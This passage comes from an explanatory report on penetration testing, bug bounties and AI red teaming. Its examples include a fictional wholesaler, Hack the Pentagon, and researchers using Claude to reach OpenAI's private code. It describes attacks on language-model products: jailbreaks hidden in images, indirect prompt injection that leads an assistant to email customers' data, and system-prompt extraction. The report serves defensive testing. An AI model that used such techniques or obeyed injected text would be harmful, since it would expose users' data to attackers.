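Penmoor switches off the old server and changes the database password, and the testers return to try the same route. Scarfone and colleagues point out that a retest can verify a repair only if it copies the original test. They mention a cheaper option, in which the responsible staff sign a description of their repairs, but warn that nobody has then checked the work. PTES treats retests largely as a contractual matter and advises testing firms to set a deadline for them, because an open-ended promise to retest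 can delay the final payment.

### How real intruders compare

Defenders have made similar lists of stages by studying real intrusions. In 2011 Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of Lockheed Martin, the US defence contractor, published one called the intrusion kill chain. The attacker begins with reconnaissance, prepares a weapon such as an infected document, delivers it and exploits a flaw. The attacker then installs software to keep access, sets up remote control and pursues the original goal. Hutchins and colleagues argued that an attacker has to complete every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

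MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue of attackers' techniques. MITRE groups the techniques by purpose and does not assume that attackers use them in a fixed order. It added reconnaissance to the main catalogue in 2020, having previously kept a separate one for what attackers do before they break in. Testers can use ATT&CK to imitate a particular criminal group, or to record which techniques a client's staff missed.

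Passive reconnaissance is very hard to detect. Penmoor cannot know who read its job advertisement or why, although it can publish less and remove user names from its price lists. Real intruders can also take as long as they like over this stage, while Penmoor's testers have three weeks for the whole job.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A client can save testers time by giving them information. RootGuard's guide defines a black-box test as one in which the testers have no prior knowledge, a grey-box test as one with limited information and a white-box test as one with full details of the system. Penmoor's test was close to black-box, because the testers received little more than the address ranges. (SP 800-115 uses the similar phrase "black hat testing" for covert tests, but that concerns what the staff know.)

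A black-box test can show what an outsider could find and reach in the time allowed. If the testers don't get in, the client learns little about the machines behind the firewall. If Penmoor's testers had missed the old server, they might never have examined the database.

For a grey-box test, Penmoor might give the testers an ordinary employee's account. The testers could then show how much damage a dishonest employee, or a criminal with an employee's stolen password, could do. They would learn less about how easily an outsider could gain that access.

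White-box testers may receive network diagrams, settings and source code. They can usually examine more of the system per day, and they can find flaws that an outsider might take months to reach. However, their success is weak evidence of how hard the attack would be without that help. Karger and Schell worked between black-box and white-box conditions, with ordinary accounts on Multics but full access to its source code. PTES suggests that a full or partial white-box test may give the client more value than a black-box one. If the same team will test from both outside and inside, Scarfone and colleagues recommend starting outside, before the testers learn things that an outsider would not know.

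### Narrow scope, short time and compliance

Testers themselves make many of the common criticisms of penetration tests. One is that the scope excludes systems that an attacker would be willing to attack. Penmoor excluded its refrigeration controls because a crash could spoil the vaccines, but the same risk makes the controls an attractive target for a blackmailer. The testers could attack a copy of the system instead, though Scarfone and colleagues note that copies usually differ from the original, so testers may miss flaws.

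Pricing can also narrow a test. PTES describes a client who pays $100,000 for a test of 100 addresses, or $1,000 each. At the same rate, a test of one critical application would cost $1,000, though it might involve far more work than a typical address. A firm that accepted this price would be tempted to do an incomplete job. PTES recommends charging for the work involved and setting goals based on what would hurt the business.

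Scarfone and colleagues concede that testers' limited time is a weakness, because attackers can take as long as they need. They also say that an assessment shows security at only one moment. Since penetration tests are expensive and risky, they suggest that one a year may be enough, with regular scans in between. This schedule is reasonable for catching known flaws, but not dangerous combinations of them. Some administrators also tighten their settings before a test and loosen them afterwards. Unannounced tests help with this, though they cost more.

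The remaining complaint is that many clients buy tests only because a rule requires one. When SP 800-115 appeared, US law required federal agencies to test their security at least once a year, and the payment-card industry has its own requirements for companies that handle card data. PTES states that "compliance does not equal security" and that compliance should be at most a secondary goal. It also advises companies with very immature security to buy a simpler vulnerability analysis first, because they would get more from it than from a full penetration test.

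Yet PTES also allows a minimal test. It describes its first level of information gathering as the "bare minimum" for claiming to have done any, and says that level is appropriate for a client who only needs to meet a compliance requirement. If Penmoor had bought an automated test of the two address ranges it first supplied, the testers would never have scanned the forgotten server, and Penmoor could still have told an auditor that it had passed.

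## Software bug bounties from Netscape to the Pentagon

Penmoor's testers would have earned the same fee even if they had found nothing, whereas bounty hunters are paid only when they find something. Companies experimented with bounties for about thirty years before the US government tried one.

### From a free car to a standing offer

In 1983 Hunter & Ready, a Californian software company, offered a Volkswagen Beetle, or "Bug", to anyone who found a bug in VRTX, its operating system for small embedded computers. The company wanted to convince buyers that VRTX was reliable, and told them in the advertisement that if they had no Beetle in their driveway after a year, there was no bug in their operating system either. But a bug could also have gone unfound because nobody had looked hard enough.

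The computer scientist Donald Knuth paid readers $2.56 for each error they found in his books because he wanted to hear about mistakes they would otherwise have ignored. For errors in TeX, his typesetting program, he doubled the reward every year until it reached $327.68. Many recipients framed his cheques instead of cashing them.

Neither offer was specifically about security. In September 1995, two Berkeley students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, showed that Netscape's web browser chose its secret encryption keys in a way an attacker could predict. The following month, Netscape offered cash for serious security flaws in the test version of its next browser, and company merchandise for lesser bugs. The company could then fix them before most users installed the finished version.

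Few companies copied Netscape at first. Someone who found a flaw in another company's software could report it without pay, publish it and risk a lawsuit, or sell it to criminals. Vulnerability brokers gave researchers a legal way to sell flaws. iDefense began buying them in 2002, and TippingPoint opened its Zero Day Initiative in 2005. Both told the software's maker about each flaw and gave their own customers early protection. Other brokers sold to governments, which might keep a flaw secret so they could use it.

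In January 2010, Google began paying researchers who reported flaws in its Chrome browser, usually $500 per flaw, and it extended the offer to its websites that November. Researchers could already test Chrome on their own computers, but the websites ran on Google's machines, so the new rules also gave them the permission they needed to attack the sites.

Microsoft resisted offering bug bounties until June 2013. Its staff had noticed that researchers often reported flaws in Internet Explorer only after the final release, because brokers did not buy flaws in test versions. Microsoft therefore offered up to $11,000 for flaws in the preview of Internet Explorer 11, when they were still cheap to fix. It also offered up to $100,000 for new techniques for bypassing Windows' built-in defences. One such technique can make many flaws exploitable, much as a universal jailbreak works for many harmful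 requests.

Google and Microsoft could staff their own programmes, but a smaller company might have nobody to read the reports and no easy way to pay a stranger abroad. Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which both started in the early 2010s, recruit researchers, sort reports and handle payments for a fee. By 2023 the two largest platforms hosted about 3,300 programmes.

### How a programme works

Suppose Penmoor now opens a bounty. It first writes the scope, which includes its ordering website but excludes the vaccine refrigerators. It also bans attacks that deceive staff or overload the site. The scope also gives researchers permission to test the systems it includes. *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015), an industry report, includes freedom from the risk of prosecution in its definition of a bounty.

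Next come the rules on eligibility. Penmoor excludes its own employees and contractors, who could create a flaw and then report it, and people it cannot lawfully pay because of sanctions. It might invite only a few dozen researchers at first, so that its staff can cope with the reports. It also publishes a table of rewards:

| Severity | Example on Penmoor's website | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A page reveals which version of a program the site runs | $100 |
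| Medium | A doctored link runs an attacker's code in a customer's browser | $500 |
| High | One customer can read another's orders | $2,500 |
| Critical | An outsider can redirect orders for controlled drugs | $10,000 |

Many programmes rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 that reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. People can disagree about the rating, and here the reward differs by $2,000 between "medium" and "high".

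A researcher who finds a flaw sends Penmoor the steps to reproduce it and evidence of what an attacker could do with it. During triage, somebody repeats those steps, checks that the flaw is in scope and searches for earlier reports of it. Penmoor pays only the first person to report each flaw. Researchers normally cannot see each other's reports, so a researcher can do as much work as the first person and get nothing. Researchers also have to hand over the details before Penmoor decides how much to pay for them. If a researcher thinks Penmoor has cheated them, a platform can mediate. After Penmoor has paid the researcher and fixed the flaw, the researcher may publish an account if the programme's terms allow it.

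Duplicates waste effort, but they can help Penmoor estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one group of researchers reports 20 different flaws and another, working separately, reports 15, of which 10 are the same. The second group found half of the first group's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws on the site, the total is

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The two groups found 25 flaws between them, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging some and checking what share of a later catch is tagged. For software, this estimate is probably too low, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Neither group would be likely to find a trapdoor like Karger and Schell's.

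### Hack the Pentagon

The US government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016. According to the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016), it covered five public websites, including defense.gov. Participants had legal consent to use specific hacking techniques on these sites. The department had no experience running a bounty, so it hired HackerOne.

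Vetting was stricter than in most commercial programmes. *Pentagon Bug Bounty Contest Uncovers at Least 100 Vulnerabilities* (Lemos, 2016) reported that participants had to pass background checks. The US Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* explains that HackerOne could quickly subcontract these checks to a private firm. Some hackers worried that the department wanted their personal details for a database of hackers, and dealing with an outside company reassured them. The department's lawyers also had to consider whether it could pay bounties to government employees.

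The first report arrived 13 minutes after the start according to the fact sheet, or seven according to Federal News Network. About 250 of the 1,410 participants submitted reports, for a total of 1,189. HackerOne triaged the reports, and 138 of them, or about 12%, were valid and unique. Many of the rest were duplicates. The department kept a team on standby to repair flaws as reports came in, held daily calls, and had a procedure for attacks on systems outside the scope. It had repaired all 138 flaws by mid-June.

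The programme cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. That is roughly $1,090 for each valid flaw, of which the finder received about $540 on average. Gizmodo reported that individuals earned between $100 and about $15,000, so the highest earner may have taken a fifth of the prize money.

Ash Carter, the defense secretary, compared this with the department's usual practice of hiring an outside firm for an audit and vulnerability assessment, which he said would cost more than $1 million, according to the news report *'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016). USDS adds that such an audit might not have provided the same coverage, and that the department's previous penetration tests had missed all 138 flaws.

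These figures are limited evidence that the bounty was cheaper than an audit. The $1 million was the department's own estimate for an audit that nobody carried out. The $150,000 was the cost of the contract, so it presumably excludes the time of the officials and existing contractors who ran the daily calls and made the repairs. Some of the flaws may also have been introduced after the last penetration test. Unlike an audit, the bounty left no record of which parts of the websites anyone had examined.

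The department was satisfied enough with the pilot to plan bounties for other parts of the military and a permanent policy under which anyone could report a flaw without fear of prosecution. According to the fact sheet, the pilot had tested bounties only on public websites.

### What bounties are worth, and to whom

David Wagner, one of the students who broke Netscape's encryption in 1995, later helped measure what bounties achieve. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of Google's and Mozilla's bounty programmes for their browsers, Chrome and Firefox.

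| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate cost over three years | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

Each programme cost a little over $190,000 a year, and Finifter and colleagues judged that both compared well with hiring full-time security researchers. SecurityWeek reported their estimate that the programmes were between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective. Such a wide range suggests that the answer depends heavily on how many flaws an employee is expected to find. Employees can also do other useful work, such as redesigning a weak component. About three-quarters of the patched flaws in both browsers were found outside the bounty programmes.

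Google usually paid small rewards for Chrome bugs, with a chance of a large one, while Mozilla paid a fixed amount for Firefox bugs. Google bought more than twice as many reports as Mozilla for about the same money. The chance of a large reward may have attracted more people, but the browsers differed in other ways too, so the comparison is not enough to establish this.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) used a larger dataset from HackerOne and also concluded that bounties are cost-effective. They estimated that a 10% increase in rewards would bring in only about 1% to 2% more valid reports. This suggests that many researchers care more about things like reputation, practice or curiosity than about money, which fits the story of Knuth's framed cheques. Ng worked for HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes, and the data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the result.

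Few people make a living from bug bounties. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who earned a reward from either browser programme had earned only one. Ryan Ellis, Katie Moussouris and colleagues reported in 2018 that even the most productive researchers averaged less than $35,000 a year from a group of HackerOne programmes, and that the same was true of Facebook's programme.

### Unpaid work, bad reports and neglected design

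Critics object that bounties rely on unpaid work. At the Pentagon, payouts to hackers averaged about $53 per participant, and more than 1,100 of the 1,410 people who signed up never submitted a report. Defenders reply that nobody has to take part, and that beginners gain experience they can show to an employer. That answer is reasonable for a student with a free weekend, but less convincing for someone who spends weeks on a difficult flaw and then learns that another researcher reported it the day before. If researchers respond as weakly to money as Sridhar and Ng estimated, companies have little reason to pay them more.

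Owners complain about bad reports. Somebody had to read all 1,189 of the Pentagon's reports to find the 138 that mattered. Platforms filter out many bad reports before the client sees them, and private programmes avoid some by inviting only researchers with a good record. Both remedies have drawbacks. A private programme, for example, may exclude an unknown researcher who would have found the worst flaw.

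A third complaint is that a company may use a bounty as a substitute for building secure software. Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bounties, has repeatedly warned companies not to open one before they can find and repair ordinary flaws themselves. A comparison of Chrome and Firefox offers some support for her view. Firefox had far more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to a difference in architecture. Chrome ran the code that handles web pages in a restricted process, so an attacker who exploited a flaw there usually needed another one to reach the rest of the computer. Mozilla could not have gained that protection by paying for individual bugs. Still, a bounty need not compete with good design. The Pentagon still had to find the flaws that earlier tests had missed in its existing websites.

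### AI and bounties in 2026

AI has made bad reports much easier to write but not much easier to check. The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of convincing but false reports, many of them apparently AI-generated. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated that fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability. But also in 2025, a researcher using AI tools sent curl a list of suspected bugs that led to dozens of fixes. His list was useful because he knew how to use the tools and checked what they produced.

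In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI. They began on 23 July with the image-upload feature of OpenAI's community forum, according to *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026). The forum ran on Discourse, a widely used program that passed certain types of image to an older software library. The library had a memory flaw that a malicious image could exploit to take control of the forum's server. The library's developers had already fixed the flaw but had not treated the fix as a security matter, and the forum was still running an unrepaired version. Discourse later gave the flaw a CVSS severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

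*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the team found the flaw with Claude Opus 4.8 but could not get the model to build a reliable exploit for Discourse's default settings. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, and the team had a working exploit overnight with that model.

People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Once the researchers controlled the forum, a separate flaw in this sign-on system let them into those users' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One user was an OpenAI employee whose Codex account had access to the company's private code. Less than 72 hours after starting, the researchers had told Codex to propose a harmless change to that code to prove what they could do, while avoiding looking at sensitive material.

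OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after receiving the hackers' report, and later paid them $6,500. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that they had spent less than $3,000 on using the AI models.

Trent objects to headlines that gave Claude the credit. He argues that people chose the target and found the weak image feature, and that OpenAI's own sign-on system let them go from the forum to the code. He is right that fixing either flaw would have blocked this route. But the newer model clearly made a difference, because the researchers had already chosen their target and found the memory flaw when Opus 4.8 failed to produce a reliable exploit. Writing such an exploit has traditionally taken a specialist days or weeks.

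The Hacktron team's award for finding a route into private source code was 6.5% of OpenAI's advertised maximum, although it covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side. OpenAI offered between $200 and $20,000 when it opened its bounty in April 2023, according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported that the company raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025.

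OpenAI raised its rewards again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws had more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The basic maximum for exceptional findings is still $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to about $172,000. One bonus rewards high-quality reports, since a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate and fix a bug. Another depends on a researcher's place in a five-tier loyalty scheme. Both favour researchers who check their work and keep contributing, which may discourage careless AI-written reports. These rewards are for ordinary security flaws, and OpenAI handles jailbreaks separately.

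OpenAI also applied the new rates to bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. Hacktron did not benefit because OpenAI had paid the team by mid-September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reported that on 6 November OpenAI announced a collaboration in which Hacktron would test whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services.

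## Microsoft's AI red team and reconnaissance against language model products

Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI through an old image library, not by manipulating a language model. A team that tests AI products has to look for both kinds of weakness. Microsoft has had such a team since 2018, and in January 2025 the team described what it had learned from testing more than 100 products that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

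### How the team describes an attack

The AI red team grew out of Microsoft's existing security red teams. At first it looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that made older machine-learning systems misclassify data. As Microsoft put language models into more of its products, the team had much more to test and also began to look for harmful content, such as dangerous advice. By October 2024 it had completed more than 80 operations. Apps and features made up 45% of the products it had tested, models tested by themselves 24%, plugins 16%, and "copilots", Microsoft's AI assistants, 15%.

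The team describes each attack under the same headings, which makes very different tests comparable. Two of its cases look like this:

| | Image-reading model | Video-processing service |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that takes an image and text and produces text | An AI application that processes users' videos |
| Actor | Hostile user | Hostile user |
| Technique | Put the harmful request inside the image | Find an outdated component, then upload a malicious video |
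| Weakness | Safety training that worked poorly for images | A known type of flaw in the old component |
| Impact | The model helps with illegal activity | The attacker reaches internal resources and gains privileges |

The actor need not be hostile. In one test, the team played a person in distress who turns to a chatbot for help. In another, it asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss, without stating their sex, and checked for bias. Threat modelling in PTES, the penetration testers' standard, covers who might attack a company and why, so it would probably miss both cases.

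When Microsoft's team tested the image-reading model, it usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the same kind of request was in an image. A team that tested only typed requests would have missed this simple jailbreak and reported that the safeguards mostly worked. Microsoft's team gave no success rates for either method, so readers can't use its results to compare this model with others or check whether a later version improved.

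The test of the video service was much closer to the work at Penmoor, the fictional wholesaler where testers got in through a forgotten server. The team scanned the services that the application used and found an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. This version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to internal machines that outsiders cannot reach. The remedy was to update FFmpeg and run it in isolation. The flaw was unrelated to the AI model, so the team could not have found it by chatting with the model.

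Microsoft's team concluded that testers should start from what the whole system can do and where people use it. The same model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patients' records, where a mistake would matter far more. A model's ability also affects which attacks are worth trying, because a small model may be unable to interpret a disguised request that a larger one may follow.

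The team also found that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics. Many academic attacks use gradients, which are calculated from a model's internals and show how to change an input to get a desired output. Most real attackers have no access to those internals, but they can often succeed by rewording a request or exploiting the software around the model.

### Automation and human judgement

More than 100 products were too many for Microsoft's team to test by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free toolkit that can send many inputs to a model, vary them and help score the answers. Automation also makes it practical to repeat an attack many times.

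The team still considered people essential. A chemist can judge whether instructions for making a poison would work, and a native speaker can recognise an insult that a translated test set would miss. People also have to decide what counts as a good answer to a distressed user. CSET similarly says that automated tools cannot choose which kinds of failure to test for, and that they work best once people have defined the task narrowly.

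Automated attackers have improved since Microsoft's account. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) points to an MIT Technology Review report on GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI built to find weaknesses in other models automatically. Such a system can do more of the searching, but people still have to define harm. A system that attacks only through prompts would also have missed the old copy of FFmpeg.

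### What testers need to know about an AI product

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' techniques, and a companion catalogue for AI called ATLAS, which draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. *ATLAS* (2026) sorts techniques under 16 purposes, including reconnaissance. Fourteen of these purposes have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack tailored to it, for example by practising on a similar model.

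OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has produced several guides to testing AI. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides a test into four phases, covering the model, its safeguards in the product, the surrounding system, and its use by people and other software. The guide lists "model reconnaissance" among the preparations. Another OWASP guide, released in November 2025, divides testing by application, model, infrastructure and data.

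Suppose Penmoor adds an AI assistant to its ordering website. Vets can ask it about medicines, check their orders and draft new ones. The assistant runs on a model that Penmoor rents from an AI developer. When Penmoor hires its testers again, they need the developer's permission as well as Penmoor's, just as they needed permission from the outside firm that hosts the website.

The testers first want to know which model the assistant uses. According to MITRE's *Discover AI Model Family*, this can help an attacker choose and tailor an attack. Penmoor's documentation may name the model, as may a blog post by an employee who worked on the project. The testers can then read published research on that model family's weaknesses. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, the testers can also practise on their own copy without sending Penmoor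 any traffic. MITRE rates collecting public models and data as "realized", meaning attackers have used the technique in real incidents.

Knowing the model also helps the testers work out who can fix a problem. Penmoor cannot retrain a rented model, but it can add a filter or remove one of the assistant's tools. OWASP's guide also suggests investigating details such as the number of layers in the model. Those details may matter to someone designing a mathematical attack, but they would rarely change the plan for Penmoor's testers. Developers of commercial models also often keep them private.

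The testers next examine the assistant's instructions, usually called the system prompt, which Penmoor supplies along with each user's messages. MITRE's *Discover LLM System Information* notes that an attacker can use them to learn what the system can do and to write better malicious prompts. They may include keywords for functions that ordinary users never see. The instructions also give the testers claims to check. For example, if Penmoor instructs the assistant never to order controlled drugs for an unlicensed customer, the testers will check whether the ordering system enforces the same rule. If it does not, one successful jailbreak could bypass the only control.

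The testers then list the data and tools that the assistant can reach, because these determine how much damage an attacker could do. OWASP describes attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, presented at a security conference in 2024, that exposed sensitive data mostly by exploiting loose search permissions rather than weaknesses in the model. At Penmoor, the assistant might look up orders with the customer's own permissions or through an account that can read every order. In the second case, a manipulated assistant could show one vet another's purchases, which Penmoor's bounty table rates as "high" severity.

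Indirect prompt injection arrives through untrusted text. Penmoor's assistant reads manufacturers' leaflets, customers' notes and product reviews. It can search the catalogue, look up orders, draft orders and send email, which gives testers twelve combinations of source and tool to consider. They would spend more time on those that could cause a serious breach, such as a hostile leaflet making the assistant email somebody's order history to a stranger, than on nuisances such as a hostile review changing a catalogue search.

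Finally, the testers need to know which filters check text before it reaches the model and which check the answer afterwards. A refusal might come from either kind of filter or from the model itself. Without knowing which, the testers cannot tell Penmoor whether several safeguards work or only one does and hides the failure of the others. They might ask Penmoor for a test copy with the filters turned off, then repeat the successful attacks on the complete product.

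OWASP has since given reconnaissance more prominence in its newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, released for public comment in mid-2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes eight phases. In one, testers gather information about the model and its defences. In another, called "surface mapping", they identify every point where somebody could reach or influence the system, and match known threats to those points to produce a test plan.

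### How this differs from scanning a network

Like the testers who scanned Penmoor's network, the AI red team begins with public information, distrusts old documents and uses what it learns to decide where to spend its time.

| On a network | In a language model product | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Software and version | Model family and version | The developer may update the model while the product looks the same |
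| Machines and services | Data sources and tools | One request may combine several of them |
| Open ports | Places where text enters | Text in an ordinary document may act as an instruction |
| Firewall | Filters before and after the model | Filters have to judge meaning and make mistakes in both directions |
| Settings files | System prompt | Some developers publish theirs |

Published system prompts have few parallels in network security. Anthropic, for example, has published the prompts for its Claude apps since 2024. MITRE's *System Prompt* treats a prompt as something an attacker may discover to get around safeguards, but a tester who extracts a published one has learned nothing new. A published prompt covers only the developer's own app, though. Penmoor writes its own instructions for the model it rents, and those could still reveal something useful.

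Another difference is that a chatbot's account of itself is unreliable. Network administrators can make a server report a false version, but a language model can convincingly describe instructions or tools that do not exist without anyone intending to deceive. The testers should therefore check the assistant's answers against Penmoor's records or its actual behavior.

Answers also vary between runs, so not finding something is weak evidence that it isn't there. If an assistant mentions a hidden tool in 5% of its answers, and the answers are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of twenty answers will mention it. With sixty answers, the chance falls to about 5%. A network scan can also miss a machine, but repeating it a minute later will generally give the same result. According to OWASP's guide, variation in answers also makes it harder to tell a successful attack from normal behaviour.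 The guide recommends statistical thresholds instead of a pass or fail.

Reconnaissance is also harder to separate from attack. Penmoor's testers could scan a login page for days without trying the leaked password, but they question and attack the assistant through the same text box, and getting it to reveal its instructions may already defeat a safeguard. ATLAS classifies much of this as "discovery", which in network security normally follows a break-in, but anybody with an account on Penmoor's website can start with it. The rules of engagement should specify which questions the testers may ask before the attack phase begins.

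Penmoor could avoid much of this guesswork by giving testers the system prompt and a list of tools. When a model is closely tied into a company's other systems, OWASP's guide recommends giving testers some knowledge or assuming that an attacker already has a foothold. The trade-off is the same as in a white-box test of a network.

### Whether AI red teaming has earned the name

Microsoft's team brought the habits of security testing to its AI work. Many other AI red teams did not, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and its US government-funded Software Engineering Institute. The paper uses an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming to compare which stages of a test each field covered.

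None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploiting ordinary software. All of them described an attack on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did. This comparison covers only what people publish, and companies rarely release the full results of tests they pay for. Microsoft's work on the video service, for example, included both a scan and an ordinary software exploit.

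Sinha and colleagues also criticise how AI red teams choose their attacks. They argue that jailbreak researchers often don't define the attacker they have in mind, or pursue small gains in success rate without asking whether a web search would provide the same information. They recommend describing specific attackers and prioritising the attacks those people would probably use. Threat modelling served the same purpose at Penmoor, where it led the testers to the database server.

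They also criticize how AI red teaming handles accountability. Cyber red teams agree on rules of engagement with the system's owner, and both share responsibility for reporting and fixing flaws. Leading AI providers' usage policies often fail to protect researchers who test in good faith, and some researchers publish without following normal disclosure practice. In one case, researchers reported a way to extract training data from a model, and OpenAI patched it. Google later released models with the same weakness, which better coordination might have prevented.

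The paper is less convincing on tools, which have been changing. Sinha and colleagues describe most AI red-teaming tools as poorly maintained research code that ignores the software around a model. But CSET found 18 tools that could run tests directly on models and five more that could assist testers, for instance by generating prompts. These counts don't establish the tools' quality, and OWASP's *AI security testing* cautions that each tool on its own list covers only some threats. MITRE (2026) has begun to connect the two fields. It has code that imitates prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and plans to add this code to Caldera, its existing program for simulating intrusions.

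Some specialists oppose combining the fields because they think AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own disclosure centres and bounty rules. They also argue that borrowing from cybersecurity could impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that unpatchable flaws, an apparent difference between the fields, also exist in cybersecurity. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so manufacturers block particular attacks and add protections that make others harder. Microsoft's team similarly aims to make attacks on AI cost more than attackers gain from them.

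Their stronger reply is that attackers do not care whether a weakness is in the model or in the software around it. That is persuasive for Penmoor's assistant, which has tools and customer data, but less so for a test of whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, because the attacker may need only an account and the right question. Such a test depends more on a chemist's judgement than on skill in moving through a network. Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend bringing in chemists or virologists for such work.

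The dispute over the name is partly about this second kind of test. CSET reports that some experts consider prompt attacks closer to stress testing, which checks how software behaves at its limits, than to red teaming in the cybersecurity sense. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* treats the practice as part of established software testing and evaluation, and urges AI specialists to draw on more than four decades of experience in that field instead of starting over. But it defines AI red teaming as third-party evaluation, which, read strictly, would exclude Microsoft's team because it tests its own company's products.

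*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) raises a more serious objection than the choice of words, arguing that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every AI risk "verge[s] on security theater". The paper, which surveys industry cases and research papers, accepts that red teaming can be valuable and proposes a list of questions to guide future exercises. Microsoft's headings identify the attacker, the weakness and the possible harm, which are some of the things a sceptical reader would ask about. For the image-reading model, that reader would also need to know how many requests the team tried and how many succeeded.

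## The DEF CON public tests of 2023 and 2024

Microsoft's red team tests the company's own products and chooses what to publish. By contrast, volunteers organised two events in 2023 and 2024 at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, where any attendee could attack a language model. Researchers had been discussing ways to bring outsiders into AI testing since at least 2018, and had already questioned how well software security methods would transfer to AI.

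### Early proposals for AI bounties

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether software companies' bug bounties would extend to AI, and whether governments or charities should pay when a developer could not, as with free machine-learning software. They also asked what "patching" an AI system would mean. They suggested that it might be better to presume every AI system vulnerable until proven secure, which would leave little reason to report each new flaw privately.

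In 2020 Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors went further and recommended that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems. They thought the comparison with software was imperfect, since AI researchers, unlike security researchers, had no norms for handling a newly discovered flaw. They also warned that a badly specified bounty could draw people into useless work, and that there might be too few capable bounty hunters to provide much assurance. But they thought it might make sense for a developer to pay for a report of a problem it could not fix, because users benefit from accurate documentation. The 2024 event at DEF CON paid people on roughly this basis.

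*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) summarised the 2020 proposals and warned that developers who offer bounties must still work to find problems before release.

### Twitter's bounty for bias

By then Twitter had run what it called the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias. Twitter's software cropped photos using a "saliency" model, which predicted where people would look. In September 2020 a user showed that the software consistently cropped Barack Obama out of a picture that also contained a white politician. A study by Twitter confirmed that the model did not treat everyone equally, and in May 2021 the company began showing many photos uncropped.

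Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, had thought of a bias bounty at DEF CON three years earlier, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). Entrants had from 30 July to 6 August 2021 to examine the model and its code. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty, which would reject reports of bias, according to the company's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reported that the prizes totaled $7,000.

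The winner showed that the model was biased towards faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Several people reported similar harms, as often happens in software bounties.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the scoring rules as the hardest part. They had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms Twitter had not thought of. A security bounty can start from a scale such as CVSS, but Twitter had to decide itself how many points each kind of harm was worth.

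*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports the objection that a company running its own bias bounty has a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the results. Twitter risked less than most companies would, because it was already phasing out the cropping. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, thought the contest interesting but argued that it mostly revealed how powerless regulators were.

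### How the 2023 event came about

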